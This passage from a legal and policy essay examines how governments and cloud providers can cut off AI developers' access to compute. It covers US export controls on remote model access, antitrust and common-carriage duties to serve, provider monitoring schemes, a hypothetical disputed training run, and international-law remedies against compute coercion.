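Lutnick relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it. The other lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says using these powers to impose a worldwide requirement on every foreign person is unprecedented.

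A more basic difficulty is that people who use Fable never receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS distinguished potential access to a technology from its release in 2016. Commerce might answer that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But people can also reverse-engineer ordinary software, and the deemed-export rules still exempt the version of a program that computers run.

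Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the government's authority more plausible. The weights fit the legal definition of technology well, and answers that help someone build a controlled cyber weapon might too. He is less sure that this could justify a ban on all foreign use, and thinks that would depend on whether Anthropic's filters worked.

Mayer Brown warns that if BIS claims power over remote access, it could extend that power to many other cloud services. BIS could then send Amazon or Google an is-informed letter requiring a licence to rent chips to a named foreign developer. The provider could cite the three advisory opinions to contest it. But Anthropic disagreed with its own letter and still complied in under five hours, because disobeying risked criminal penalties. A cloud provider would have even less reason to resist, since it would lose one customer's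 rent rather than its own newest product.

### Notice, criteria and appeal

The law gives the recipient of an is-informed letter little protection. Kessler told Congress that, to send one, BIS does not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. The power over emerging technologies does come with an interagency and public notice process. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it thought it could skip it (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

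The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that in the 30 June settlement, Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The settlement also gave customers no say.

A company can apply for a licence, or appeal to the under secretary who heads BIS, but the restriction normally stays in force during an appeal. The 2018 Act exempts most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing a federal agency. A developer could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Even if it won an early order as quickly as Anthropic did against Hegseth, it would go without compute for about a month.

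The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes that before the government restricts a closed American model, it should have to show that no open or foreign model already offers the same capability. That test is sensible for finished models but would protect few compute customers. American companies and Nvidia chips dominate the compute market, so officials could easily show that a developer had no equal alternative. A better rule for compute would require evidence about what the customer is doing with the machines.

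### Should Commerce control remote access?

The strongest argument for controlling remote access is the amount of compute China rents. IAPS cites reports that Chinese users could have remote access to 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would increase China's total supply of advanced AI compute by about 60% in 2026. If the United States is right to keep these chips from Chinese military developers, it makes little sense to let them rent the same chips abroad. Rental controls can also be more precise than chip controls, because a provider can stop serving one customer without affecting others.

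A complete ban has a drawback even for security. A provider can monitor how much compute a tenant uses and cut off service later, but nobody in the United States could do that to a cluster of Chinese-made chips. This favours conditional licences over a complete ban, at least for customers without military links.

None of this requires power over developers in friendly countries, but the House bill would grant it, and the bill's reference to foreign policy could cover much more than military threats. Suppose the United States were in a dispute with a European country over a tax on technology companies. Commerce could require licences for that country's developers to rent American-controlled chips, then delay the licences until the country changed the tax. A court might find that Commerce had invented the risk it cited, but the developers would be without compute while they waited for the ruling.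 There is no sign that Commerce plans to do this, but the bill has no specific safeguard against it.

The June directive has made allies nervous. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. The Blaze's opinion article *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026) accepts that the remote-access loophole exists but argues that friendly countries will build alternatives if Washington can cut them off under vague rules. The Senate bill avoids most of this danger by naming the countries it covers. If it also covered managed training services, as IAPS suggests, it would close more of the loophole without reaching most allied developers.

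### What China could do

China is developing similar powers over finished models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users. It already reviews AI systems before release to control their content, and could adapt that process to assess safety. Compliance Week argues that Beijing could control who receives a model and whether its weights leave the country with few additions to the framework it published in 2023.

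Chinese export controls could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded, but they could block the release of the next generation abroad. Foreign developers who see Chinese models as insurance against an American cut-off would then have to rely on ageing versions.

There is much less evidence about Chinese control of rented compute. Beijing could pressure foreign developers who rent from Chinese cloud providers by ordering the providers to stop serving them. No such order is publicly known, and far fewer leading developers depend on Chinese clouds than on American ones.

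## Could the law oblige providers to serve AI developers, and when could they still refuse?

Competition law in the United States and the EU gives most AI developers no right to rent compute. A legislature could create that right by regulating cloud providers somewhat like railways or telephone companies, while letting them refuse dangerous uses and turn developers away when they have no spare capacity. The most practical version would protect developers that already have a contract, because they lose the most from being cut off and continuing to serve them takes no chips from anyone else.

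These rules would mainly restrain a provider's own decisions. A provider that obeyed a binding government order would usually have a defence.

### The American duty to deal

A duty to deal is a legal obligation on a firm to supply a customer it would rather refuse. American companies are generally free to choose their customers, and the best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). One company owned three of the four mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years sold a joint ski pass with Highlands, which owned the fourth. In the late 1970s the larger company ended the arrangement and refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at full retail price. Highlands' market share fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld a verdict for Highlands because the larger company had given up sales and annoyed its own customers, with no convincing reason except to hurt a rival.

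The Court narrowed this exception in *Trinko* (2004). A federal telecoms law required Verizon to share its network with rivals, and a customer of one rival complained that Verizon had handled the rival's orders badly. The Court rejected the antitrust claim, partly because Verizon had never chosen to sell those services. It placed *Aspen Skiing* near the outer limit of antitrust liability. It also warned that forced sharing can discourage investment and make judges set prices and terms, which they do badly.

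A cloud provider that drops a rival developer looks more like the ski company than like Verizon, because it already rents the same machines to the public. But the ski company lost money by refusing Highlands. During a chip shortage, a provider could rent the machines the developer had been using to another customer almost at once, so a court would find it harder to infer that the provider had given up profit to hurt a rival.

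The rule also applies only to a firm that has monopoly power or is close to getting it. American courts seldom find such power in a company with less than half the market, and Amazon, the largest cloud provider, has roughly 30%. A developer could argue for a narrower market, such as clusters large enough to train a frontier model, but would still have to show that one company dominated that market. A new customer would have a weaker case than an existing one because the provider would not have ended an earlier relationship. Ramzanali (2025) notes in *How to Regulate the Cloud* that American courts have disfavoured equal-access rules in recent decades.

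A joint refusal would be easier to challenge. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft agreed to drop a developer, the developer could sue them for conspiring without proving that any of them had a monopoly.

### The European tests

EU law forbids dominant companies from abusing their market position, and a company can be dominant with less than half the market. In *United Brands* (1978), the EU's Court of Justice found that a banana supplier with 40% to 45% of the market was dominant and had abused its position by cutting off a long-standing Danish distributor that had promoted a rival's bananas. The Court held that a dominant company may defend its commercial interests, but its response must be proportionate. A dominant cloud provider that closed a developer's account because the developer also used a competing cloud would probably break the same rule.

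The Court has been less generous to new customers. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted to use a larger publisher's home-delivery network. The Court held that the smaller publisher would have to prove that refusal would probably eliminate all competition from its newspaper, that the refusal had no objective justification, and that no workable substitute existed. The newspaper could use the post or sell through shops. Showing that a second delivery network would be uneconomic for such a small paper was not enough. A developer would face a similar problem, because xAI and others have shown that a large company can build its own training cluster.

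In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU relaxed the *Bronner* test for some digital platforms. Enel, an Italian energy company, had launched an app in 2018 for finding and reserving charging stations. Google refused to make it work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen, and Italy's competition authority fined Google over €102 million (SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking’s refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025)). *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025) held that a dominant company's refusal can be abusive even if access would only make the app more attractive.

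Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) explains how the Court distinguished *Bronner*. The Austrian publisher in that case had built its delivery network for its own use, while Google had built Android Auto for other companies to use too. A dominant platform may have to develop the missing software in return for fair payment, unless it has security or technical grounds to refuse (Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025)).

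| Case | What the developer would have to show | Prospects against a cloud provider |
|---|---|---|
| *Aspen Skiing* and *Trinko* (US) | Monopoly power, and usually a profitable relationship that the provider ended at a cost to itself | Poor, especially for a new customer |
| *United Brands* (EU) | Dominance, and a disproportionate cut-off of a regular customer | Good if the provider is dominant |
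| *Bronner* (EU) | Dominance, no workable substitute, and the loss of all competition from the developer | Poor while other large clusters exist |
| *Android Auto* (EU) | Dominance, and a platform built for others to use | Uncertain, and poor if the machines are full |

Cloud providers build their services for other companies, so *Android Auto* looks more helpful to developers than *Bronner*. But adding an app to a car's screen takes nothing away from other apps, whereas giving chips to one developer leaves fewer for the rest. A court might well accept a lack of spare machines as a justification for refusal. A provider could also argue that it had built a particular cluster to train its own models, which would bring back the stricter *Bronner* test. *Android Auto* fits better when a provider drops a rival's finished model from its catalogue, which denies the model to users but doesn't affect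 the compute the developer rents.

All these cases are slow. More than six years passed between the launch of Enel's app and the Court's ruling. Competition authorities can order a company to restore service while they investigate, but they rarely do.

### Common carriage for cloud

Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that competition cases will not be enough, because they take years and each one deals only with past conduct. They would add rules that apply before any dispute begins, modelled on those for networks and utilities. The rules include equal treatment of customers, open access, price regulation and separation of cloud from other businesses.

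The oldest legal duty to serve is common carriage, which requires carriers and similar businesses to serve anyone who asks on reasonable, equal terms. The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 required American railways to charge reasonable prices, publish them and stop favouring some shippers over others. Congress applied similar rules to telephone companies in 1934. Carriers could always refuse people who would not pay, goods that were too dangerous, and anyone once they were full.

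Ramzanali has drafted a bill that would bring part of this tradition to cloud computing. It would forbid providers from discriminating among "similarly situated users" in access, price or quality of service. A provider's own AI division would count as a user, so the provider could not give it priority for scarce chips. Providers would also have to publish their policies on denying service.

Under the bill, customers could sue for three times their losses. In the earlier example, a two-week suspension cost a developer $160 million, and it could recover almost none of that under Amazon's standard contract. The bill would let it claim $480 million if it proved discrimination, which is enough to make a provider think carefully before closing an account. Companies controlled by foreign adversaries could not sue, but other foreign developers apparently could.

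However, the draft bill bans unequal treatment without separately requiring providers to serve anyone. A provider that gave every customer one day's notice before cutting off service would be treating them equally, and the bill sets no minimum notice and creates no quick appeal. Courts would also have to decide what "similarly situated" means. A developer that has passed a safety audit is arguably in a different position from one that has refused an audit, but the bill gives no guidance on such differences.

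### Separating cloud from AI

Equal treatment is hard to enforce when a provider competes with its customers, because it can always find a technical reason to serve its own AI division first. A separation rule would remove the motive by forbidding one company to own both a cloud business and an AI business. Congress used this approach in 1906 to separate railways from coal mining.

Ramzanali's bill would give cloud providers 12 months to separate from businesses that develop, sell or use AI models, with an exception for AI that only improves the cloud service. The word "use" seems much too broad, since almost every large business now uses AI. Even a narrower rule would force Google to separate its cloud division from the developers of Gemini.

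The break-up would also have to settle who keeps the chips, because the bill exempts companies that run data centres only for themselves. If Google's AI division left with most of the company's AI chips, it could lawfully stop renting them out, and outside developers would have fewer to choose from.

Some developers might even lose protection under the bill. Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, so cutting off Anthropic's compute would damage Amazon's own investment. The bill would ban such a stake if it gave Amazon sensitive information or influence over Anthropic's strategy. A cloud company with no stake in any developer would have less reason to favour one, but also less reason to defend one against government pressure.

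### The EU Data Act and the missing chips

A developer that can easily switch providers has less need for a law obliging its current provider to keep serving it. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives cloud customers a right to switch. As adopted, it lets a provider demand no more than two months' notice and normally requires it to complete the move within 30 days. If that is technically impossible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer then has at least 30 more days to retrieve its data. Meyers and Bourreau (2025) note in *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* that providers must stop charging for switching, including data transfer, by 12 January 2027. The ban on fees does not cover services largely custom-built for one customer, which might include a dedicated training cluster.

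A large developer can move its data more easily than it can replace its chips. Transferring a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of training data and saved models over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take about 22 hours and, at an illustrative five cents per gigabyte, cost $50,000. Abolishing that fee would make almost no difference to the developer in the earlier model, which loses $80 million a week when 40% of its compute is gone. It would still have to find thousands of suitable chips, and the Data Act does not require the new provider to have any.

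Software causes further delay. Ramzanali notes that customers who change clouds may spend weeks or months reworking their code. Meyers and Bourreau add that a developer that adapts a model with a provider's proprietary tools may get access to the model's answers but not to the adapted model itself. Such a developer would gain more from a right to take the model's weights with it than from a free transfer.

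The Data Act is also designed for customers who choose to leave, so it is less clear that it would help a developer whose account the provider had already closed. It will probably be most useful to developers running finished models, which are easier to move.

### Scarcity, new rivals and investment

A duty to serve would not increase the supply of chips. If a provider has 100,000 chips and its customers want 150,000, the law can only influence which customers get fewer than they want. A queue favours whoever asked first, an auction favours the richest, and equal cuts could leave every developer with too few chips for a frontier training run.

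Any duty to accept new customers should therefore apply only to machines that nobody has reserved. But scarcity is a poor reason to let a provider evict a developer that pays its bills and follows the rules. Keeping that developer doesn't add to demand, and eviction would force it to look for chips when they are scarce.

Opponents of regulation also point to the growing number of providers. Copenhagen Economics' *Compute for Gen AI* (2025), which Amazon's cloud division commissioned, found more than 100 providers and concluded that intervention "may be premature". It cites a Google Cloud survey in which 93% of organisations developing or using AI obtained compute from more than one source. It also reports that rents for popular AI chips fell from a peak of $8 in 2023 to less than $2 in 2024. Meyers and Bourreau, whose research had support from Amazon, Microsoft and two telecoms regulators,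 list 13 developers, eight of which used at least two large cloud companies.

This evidence is more informative about inference than about training. Copenhagen Economics could not determine whether all the providers it studied offered interchangeable services, and Meyers and Bourreau acknowledge that some smaller providers cannot afford to offer training. In their figures, the three largest companies had about 75% of the public cloud market but won almost all new AI projects. Both studies date from mid-2025, before the rise in chip rents in 2026. A developer could therefore have 100 possible suppliers and still find none able to continue a large training run.

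Whether a duty to serve would discourage investment depends on its terms. If a regulator set a low price, cloud providers would earn less from new data centres and would probably build fewer. A duty to serve at the market price should have a much smaller effect, because providers already sell to the public at that price.

Ramzanali's proposed ban on discounts for customers who commit to spend a certain amount looks riskier. A developer's promise to rent a cluster for several years makes it easier for the provider to borrow to build it. The bill would also ban the free credits that help new developers get started. Meyers and Bourreau think discounts are generally good for competition, unless they tie a developer to a single provider. A regulator could ban exclusive terms without banning every discount.

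### Providers as regulators' helpers

Other researchers want providers to have a duty to refuse some customers. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and regulators, much as banks help enforce laws against money laundering. Providers would secure models against theft, record how much compute each customer used, verify what customers tell regulators, and restrict access for those who break the rules. The scheme would cover only the few customers with enough compute to build frontier models.

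Providers already collect much of the information they would need. They can use billing records to calculate the maximum size of any training run. Power use and network traffic can also help identify training. Tens of thousands of chips working at a steady rate for weeks, with little external traffic, are probably training a model.

The provider cannot tell from any of this whether the training is safe. It would have to look at confidential files to see what data a developer is using or whether the developer has run a required test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually help. This is hardware that can prove a particular fact about a job while keeping everything else secret, but in 2024 they considered its use for this purpose unproven in practice.

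Automatic detection also makes mistakes. Heim and colleagues cite research in which software identified types of AI job with 95% accuracy, and warn that a 5% error rate may still be too high. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which break a rule, and its software classifies both violations and compliant jobs correctly 95% of the time. It would flag nine or ten of the violations along with about 50 compliant jobs, so roughly five out of six alarms would be false. A provider should therefore ask the customer about a flagged job before considering a shutdown.

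### Checking who the customer is

Enforcement of this kind depends on knowing who is renting the machines. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, suggest identity checks for anyone using more than a set amount of compute. Providers would report customers who matched a government's description of high-risk users, and would refuse service if the government required it. They prefer this scheme to a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds, since a ban would give up the oversight the scheme provides.

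The US Commerce Department proposed identity checks for foreign cloud customers in January 2024. In September 2025, Ramzanali was still urging Congress to have the rule completed, but without its requirement to report large AI training runs.

Identity checks would also make coercion easier, because a provider cannot carry out a government order to drop every developer from a particular country unless it knows who they are. But good records of how the provider shared out scarce chips could help a developer prove discrimination. The law could require providers to keep both kinds of record and limit what a government may demand from them without a binding order.

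Heim and colleagues worry that a provider with a financial stake in a developer might help it hide violations. A provider that competes with the developer is tempted to find violations where there are none. In either case, someone other than the provider should have the final say. Heim and colleagues also call for formal rules on who may use compute at large scale and a way to appeal and correct mistakes, so their proposal is compatible with a duty to serve.

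### A test for legitimate refusal

The law could oblige a provider both to serve developers and to stop dangerous ones if it set out how the provider must decide. The time limits below are illustrative.

| Requirement | What the provider would have to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Published grounds | Rely on a rule that it published before the dispute and applies to its own AI division | No new grounds once the dispute begins |
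| Notice | Tell the developer which rule it may have broken, on what evidence, and how to restore access | 12 weeks before ending a large training contract, except in an emergency |
| Proportionate steps | Use the mildest measure that would work, such as pausing one job before closing the account | For as long as the problem lasts |
| Emergency suspension | Act at once if waiting would risk serious harm, and notify the reviewer | 72 hours, unless the reviewer extends it |
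| Independent review | Give its evidence to a reviewer with no stake in either company | First decision within 72 hours, final decision within two weeks |

The 12-week notice period matches the time the developer in the earlier example needed to move. The notice period in Amazon's standard terms is 30 days.

While a provider's decision to cut off a developer is under review, the provider should keep the developer's saved models and reserve the machines the developer was renting. Otherwise the provider could rent those machines to someone else within hours, and a developer that won its case would have none to return to. The developer would keep paying rent during the review and get that money back if it won.

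Speed matters as much as fairness in these disputes. Parler waited ten days for a judge's first ruling, and Anthropic waited 27. A permanent panel with its own engineers could decide faster than a court that has to learn the technology from the parties. The panel could make the provider show that a government order existed, that it was binding, and that the provider had cut off no more than the order required. It could not cancel a valid order, and it would not replace the constitutional right to a hearing.

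If the panel misses its deadline, access should return automatically in most disputes, because a provider could otherwise win by delaying. For a small group of extreme risks, such as help with biological weapons, the suspension should continue until the panel decides. The law would need to define those risks narrowly, because providers would have a reason to describe ordinary disputes as extreme ones.

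### A disputed training run

Suppose a developer called Larch rents 40,000 chips from a provider called Northgate, which also trains its own models. Northgate's published rules require an outside safety test before anyone trains a model on data about dangerous viruses. A former Larch employee tells Northgate that Larch has started training on such data without the test. Larch also runs a popular chatbot on other Northgate machines.

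Northgate can confirm from its records that Larch is doing a large training run, but not what data it is using. Northgate asks Larch, which denies the accusation but sends no proof. The harm could be severe and the run is due to finish on Wednesday, so Northgate pauses it, saves a copy of the half-trained model and notifies the panel. It leaves the chatbot running, so Larch loses compute for training but its users keep access to the finished model. Closing the whole account would have failed the proportionality test, because nobody had made any accusation about the chatbot.

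That evening Northgate sends Larch a written notice. In it, Northgate names the rule, describes the accusation without identifying the employee, and says Larch can restart the run by proving it passed the test. The panel's engineers examine Larch's list of training data and its test report in confidence, so Northgate never sees a competitor's secrets.

If the panel finds a valid test report on Thursday, the run resumes from the saved copy. At an assumed cost of $40 million for each week of delay, Larch has lost about $17 million in three days. If Northgate had closed its account and Larch had needed 12 weeks to move, it would have lost $480 million. Northgate should refund the rent for the three days, but it should not have to pay the $17 million if it acted on credible information. Providers that risked such a bill would hesitate to stop a dangerous run. If Northgate had invented the accusation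 or ignored proof that it was false, it should pay for Larch's full loss.

If Larch hasn't done the test, the run stays paused until Larch does it or removes the data. Northgate could close the account only if Larch refused to do either or secretly restarted the run.

The case is harder if the panel finds that Northgate's own AI division has trained on similar data without a test. Northgate has then broken its duty to treat its customers and itself alike, but the panel should pause both runs, because letting Larch continue would add a second unsafe one.

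Suppose Northgate offers to restart Larch's run if Larch agrees to stop renting from other providers. That demand has nothing to do with virus data, so Northgate is using the pause for coercive denial. The panel should strike out the demand and penalise Northgate for making it. But the panel should still keep the run paused if there is good evidence of danger, because Northgate's motives do not affect how dangerous the model is.

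## Does international law forbid a state to apply pressure through compute?

International law probably does not forbid a state from making its cloud providers cut off one foreign developer, even to force another government to change a law. Under customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow because they consider them binding, states are largely free to stop trading with each other. A treaty can remove that freedom, but few treaties clearly cover compute. Most remedies also take far longer than the 12 weeks the developer in the earlier example needed to find other machines.

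Suppose a country, Belmar, taxes large foreign technology companies. Arden, the home state of most of them, orders a cloud provider to stop serving Belmar's leading AI developer until Belmar repeals the tax. The developer trains its models on machines it rents from this provider in Belmar, so the order is a coercive denial of compute. The means is hypothetical, but the demand is realistic. President Trump has threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" on countries that keep digital taxes or rules he considers discriminatory, thinktank.vision reports.

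| Route | Who can claim | Against whom | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-intervention, sovereignty or a commerce treaty | Belmar | Arden | International Court of Justice, if both states have accepted its jurisdiction | Nearly 27 months in the Nicaragua case, with an interim order after one |
| Trade law | Belmar | Arden | World Trade Organization panel | 31 months in the Russia transit case |
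| Investment treaty | The developer | Arden, if the developer has an investment there | Arbitration | Usually three to five years |
| Countermeasures | Belmar | Arden | None, because Belmar acts by itself | Days or weeks, after notice |
| EU Anti-Coercion Instrument | The EU, if Belmar is a member | Arden | European Commission and Council | Up to about 15 months at the normal limits |

### The Nicaragua judgment

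The principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another in matters that the other has a right to decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. The leading statement of the principle is in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), a ruling on American support for rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The Court required both that the intervention concern such a matter and that it use coercion, which the Court called the "very essence" of prohibited intervention.

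Arming and training the rebels met both conditions. Nicaragua also complained of economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid in April 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90% in September 1983 and banned trade in May 1985. Nicaragua's lawyers conceded that some of these steps were lawful in themselves, but argued that together they amounted to intervention. The Court rejected this in one sentence, without giving reasons. Later in the judgment it said that a state need not keep trading with another longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it.

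### Is ending a compute service different?

Arden would rely heavily on that judgment. The American embargo covered trade with a whole country, while Arden has stopped one service to one company. If the embargo was not unlawful intervention, it is hard to see why the smaller measure would be.

Belmar could answer that the Court ruled only on the measures before it, and that Arden has attached an explicit demand to its order. *Revisiting Coercion* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of coercion. In extortion, a state harms or threatens to harm another to extract a concession. In control, a state takes away another's ability to carry out its own choices, for example by hacking an election, and need not demand anything. Arden's order is a clear case of extortion. *Revisiting Coercion* also warns against excluding economic measures from the definition just because some of them seem justified.

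But states have not settled how much harm is enough, and *On Coercion in International Law* (2019) notes that international law has never defined coercion. Denmark accepts that measures short of force can be coercive, but its example is altering electronic ballots, a much more direct attack on political choice than denying compute. Governments' conduct also weakens Belmar's case, because customary law depends partly on what states do, and both the United States and the EU use economic sanctions to pressure other governments. Lawfare points out that the EU, a vocal critic of digital "kill switches", triggered one when its sanctions led Microsoft to suspend service to Nayara.

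Belmar would therefore probably lose a claim over one developer. It would have a much better case if Arden ordered every provider to stop serving the country, because hospitals, courts and tax offices might stop working. Belmar's government would then be losing control of its own functions as well as being penalized for its policy.

Belmar could also have trouble with the second element, freedom to decide. A state may normally tax whom it likes, but Belmar may have promised in a trade agreement not to discriminate against foreign companies. According to *Revisiting Coercion*, pressuring a state to keep an existing legal obligation is generally not prohibited intervention. ITIF (2026), an American technology think tank, goes further, arguing that a country may respond whenever a partner's rules disproportionately burden its leading companies. Such a burden may be a reason to negotiate or retaliate,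 but it is not by itself a breach of any obligation.

The principle protects only states. If Arden had demanded that the developer change its own terms of service, as Hegseth demanded of Anthropic, Arden would not have been coercing Belmar's government. The developer would have to rely on contracts and national law.

### What a commerce treaty can add

Nicaragua had more success with its claim under its 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce with the United States. The treaty guaranteed freedom of commerce and required a year's notice of termination, but the United States imposed the embargo on the same day it gave notice. The International Court of Justice held, by twelve votes to three, that the embargo breached the treaty.

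The treaty made an exception for measures "necessary" to protect a party's essential security interests. The Court decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary, because the text did not refer to what a party "considers necessary". It found no evidence that Nicaragua's policies had become a threat in May 1985, after the United States had already been criticising them for four years.

A treaty like this would give Belmar its strongest legal claim, if it covered computing services. The United States still has similar treaties with Germany, Japan and several other allies. They are older than cloud computing but may still cover it. In 2009 the Court read "commerce" in a treaty of 1858 to include services such as carrying tourists.

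Winning in court might not restore the developer's access. The United States stopped taking part in the Nicaragua case in January 1985 and never paid compensation, and Nicaragua dropped its claim in 1991. In 2018 Iran used a similar treaty to win an interim order against some American sanctions within 11 weeks of suing, and the United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty the same day the order was issued. Neither the United States nor China accepts the Court's general jurisdiction, so without a suitable treaty Belmar could sue either country only with that country's consent.

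### Sovereignty in cyberspace

Belmar could also claim that Arden violated its sovereignty, meaning Belmar's exclusive authority over its own territory. This claim would not require proof of coercion. The closest worked example is *Scenario 24* from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. In it, a government facing protests cuts its country off from the internet, which also disconnects a neighbouring country and disrupts hospitals, banks and the police there. *Scenario 24* concludes that the first state violated its neighbour's sovereignty by interfering with government functions, even though it acted at home and did not aim to cause disruption abroad.

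That reasoning would help Belmar if Arden had cut off cloud services to its hospitals and police. It does little for a private AI developer, whose work is not a government function. Belmar also cannot object merely because the machines are on its soil, since Arden, as the provider's home state, can claim jurisdiction too.

Telecommunications law is even less helpful. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union lets a state suspend international telecommunications if it notifies other members. Egypt shut down its internet in 2011 without giving that notice, but the *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of international law in cyberspace, treats the shutdown itself as within Egypt's rights.

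States also disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace or only a principle behind other rules. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) sorts them into three camps. France and the African Union hold that a state breaks the law whenever it accesses computer networks in another state without authorisation. Most Western states accept that sovereignty is a rule, but require physical damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions for a violation. Britain denies that a rule has formed yet, and the United States avoids committing itself. A strict rule would make many operations by British and American agencies in foreign networks unlawful.

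### Did a weak rule leave AI infrastructure exposed?

Kurosaki argues that by keeping the rule weak to protect their own hacking, states have left their AI infrastructure less protected. Stealing a copy of a model's weights is hard to fit into the existing rules because it causes no damage or loss of functionality and forces no government to change a policy. Corrupting a model's training data can be just as hard to fit. Researchers showed that an attacker could have tampered with parts of major training datasets for as little as $60, and the effects might stay hidden for months or years. The United States and Britain treat AI systems as strategic assets, but they may have no clear legal basis for calling such operations unlawful or for taking countermeasures.

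Defenders of a weaker rule point out that states have traditionally tolerated spying, and that the United States can impose sanctions or bring criminal charges without proving a breach of international law. They add that China and Russia champion cyber sovereignty but are often accused of violating it, so a strict rule might mainly restrain the states that take it seriously. Kurosaki anticipates some of these objections and answers that sanctions come after the harm, and that allies need a shared legal finding before they can respond together with more than ordinary sanctions. Kurosaki also argues that a rule survives violations as long as the violators deny them instead of claiming a right to commit them. This last argument explains how a strict rule could exist, but it doesn't show that the rule would keep model weights safe.

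Kurosaki's argument is about theft and tampering. A stricter rule on intrusion would do little to stop denial of compute, because a provider that closes an account is using authorised access to its own machines. If Arden's hackers shut down the data centre instead, the loss of functionality would probably violate the more permissive Western rule too. Britain's approach might even suit Belmar, because Britain relies on a broad reading of non-intervention instead of a sovereignty rule.

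### Trade law and its security exception

As EUbusiness notes, the World Trade Organization (WTO) does not hear complaints about coercion as such. Belmar would therefore have to show that Arden broke a specific trade rule. The obvious place to look for one is the General Agreement on Trade in Services, whose members promise to open listed parts of their markets to foreign suppliers. Many members have listed computer services. But the agreement protects foreign suppliers more than foreign customers, and it does not generally forbid a state to stop its own companies from serving customers abroad.

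The developer would count as a foreign supplier if it sold its AI service to customers in Arden. The agreement forbids a member to treat one country's suppliers worse than another's. Belmar could argue that Arden had denied the developer the compute it needs to serve those customers, without restricting developers from other countries. That argument is untested, and Belmar would have an easier case if Arden had barred its residents from using the developer's finished model, since that would directly restrict a foreign supplier's sales. The United States has already granted access to a finished model selectively, restoring Mythos 5 to chosen organisations first. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that access to models is becoming an instrument of "alignment diplomacy".

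Arden would answer that its security justified the order. The services agreement lets a member take action that "it considers necessary" to protect essential security interests in a war "or other emergency in international relations". The United States has long maintained that each member alone judges whether this exception applies. In 2019 a WTO panel rejected that view in a dispute over Russian limits on Ukrainian freight crossing Russia. The panel was interpreting the same words in the agreement on goods.

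It held that a panel must decide for itself whether an emergency exists. Armed conflict or a severe international crisis qualifies, but an ordinary political or economic dispute does not. A state may largely define its own security interests, if it does so in good faith and its measure is plausibly connected to them. Russia won because its conflict with Ukraine was plainly an emergency. A dispute over Belmar's tax would almost certainly not qualify.

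But a ruling for Belmar might never take effect. In December 2022, WTO panels rejected the same security defence and ruled against American steel and aluminium tariffs. The United States blocked the rulings by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019. Even a final ruling normally requires a state only to change its measure in future, so the developer would get nothing for its lost training time.

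### Investment treaties

Investment arbitration is the only one of these routes that would let the developer sue a state. Belmar and Arden would need a treaty that allows such claims, and the developer would need an investment in Arden. Renting machines in Belmar does not count, but a subsidiary or data centre in Arden might. Perhaps a long lease on a training cluster in Arden would too, if the developer had committed money and taken a real risk. A developer with a qualifying investment could argue that Arden's order was arbitrary or had destroyed the investment's value.

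Many developers would have no investment treaty to use. The United States has none that would let investors from Britain, France, Germany, India or Japan take such a claim to arbitration. Some newer treaties let the state judge what its own security requires. Arbitrators usually award money, which might compensate a developer that survived but would not keep its training run going.

Arden's provider could have a better claim than the developer. If Belmar seized the data centre to keep the machines running, the provider might sue Belmar over its lost investment under the same kind of treaty.

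### Countermeasures

Belmar could act much faster by taking countermeasures itself. A countermeasure is an act that would normally break an international obligation but is lawful as a response to another state's earlier breach. Belmar might, for example, stop protecting some of Arden's patents. It would first have to call on Arden to stop and offer to negotiate, though it could take urgent steps to protect its rights. Its response would have to be proportionate and could not involve force.

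All this depends on Arden having broken the law first. If its order was lawful, Belmar may respond only with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cancelling government contracts with Arden's companies. If Belmar went further and a tribunal later sided with Arden, Belmar would be in breach. WTO members have also agreed not to retaliate for breaches of trade rules until the organisation authorises it.

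A targeted state's allies could offer only limited help. The International Court of Justice held that Nicaragua's alleged interference in El Salvador could justify countermeasures by El Salvador itself, but not by the United States as a third state. States still disagree about how far this limit applies to peaceful countermeasures.

### The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument

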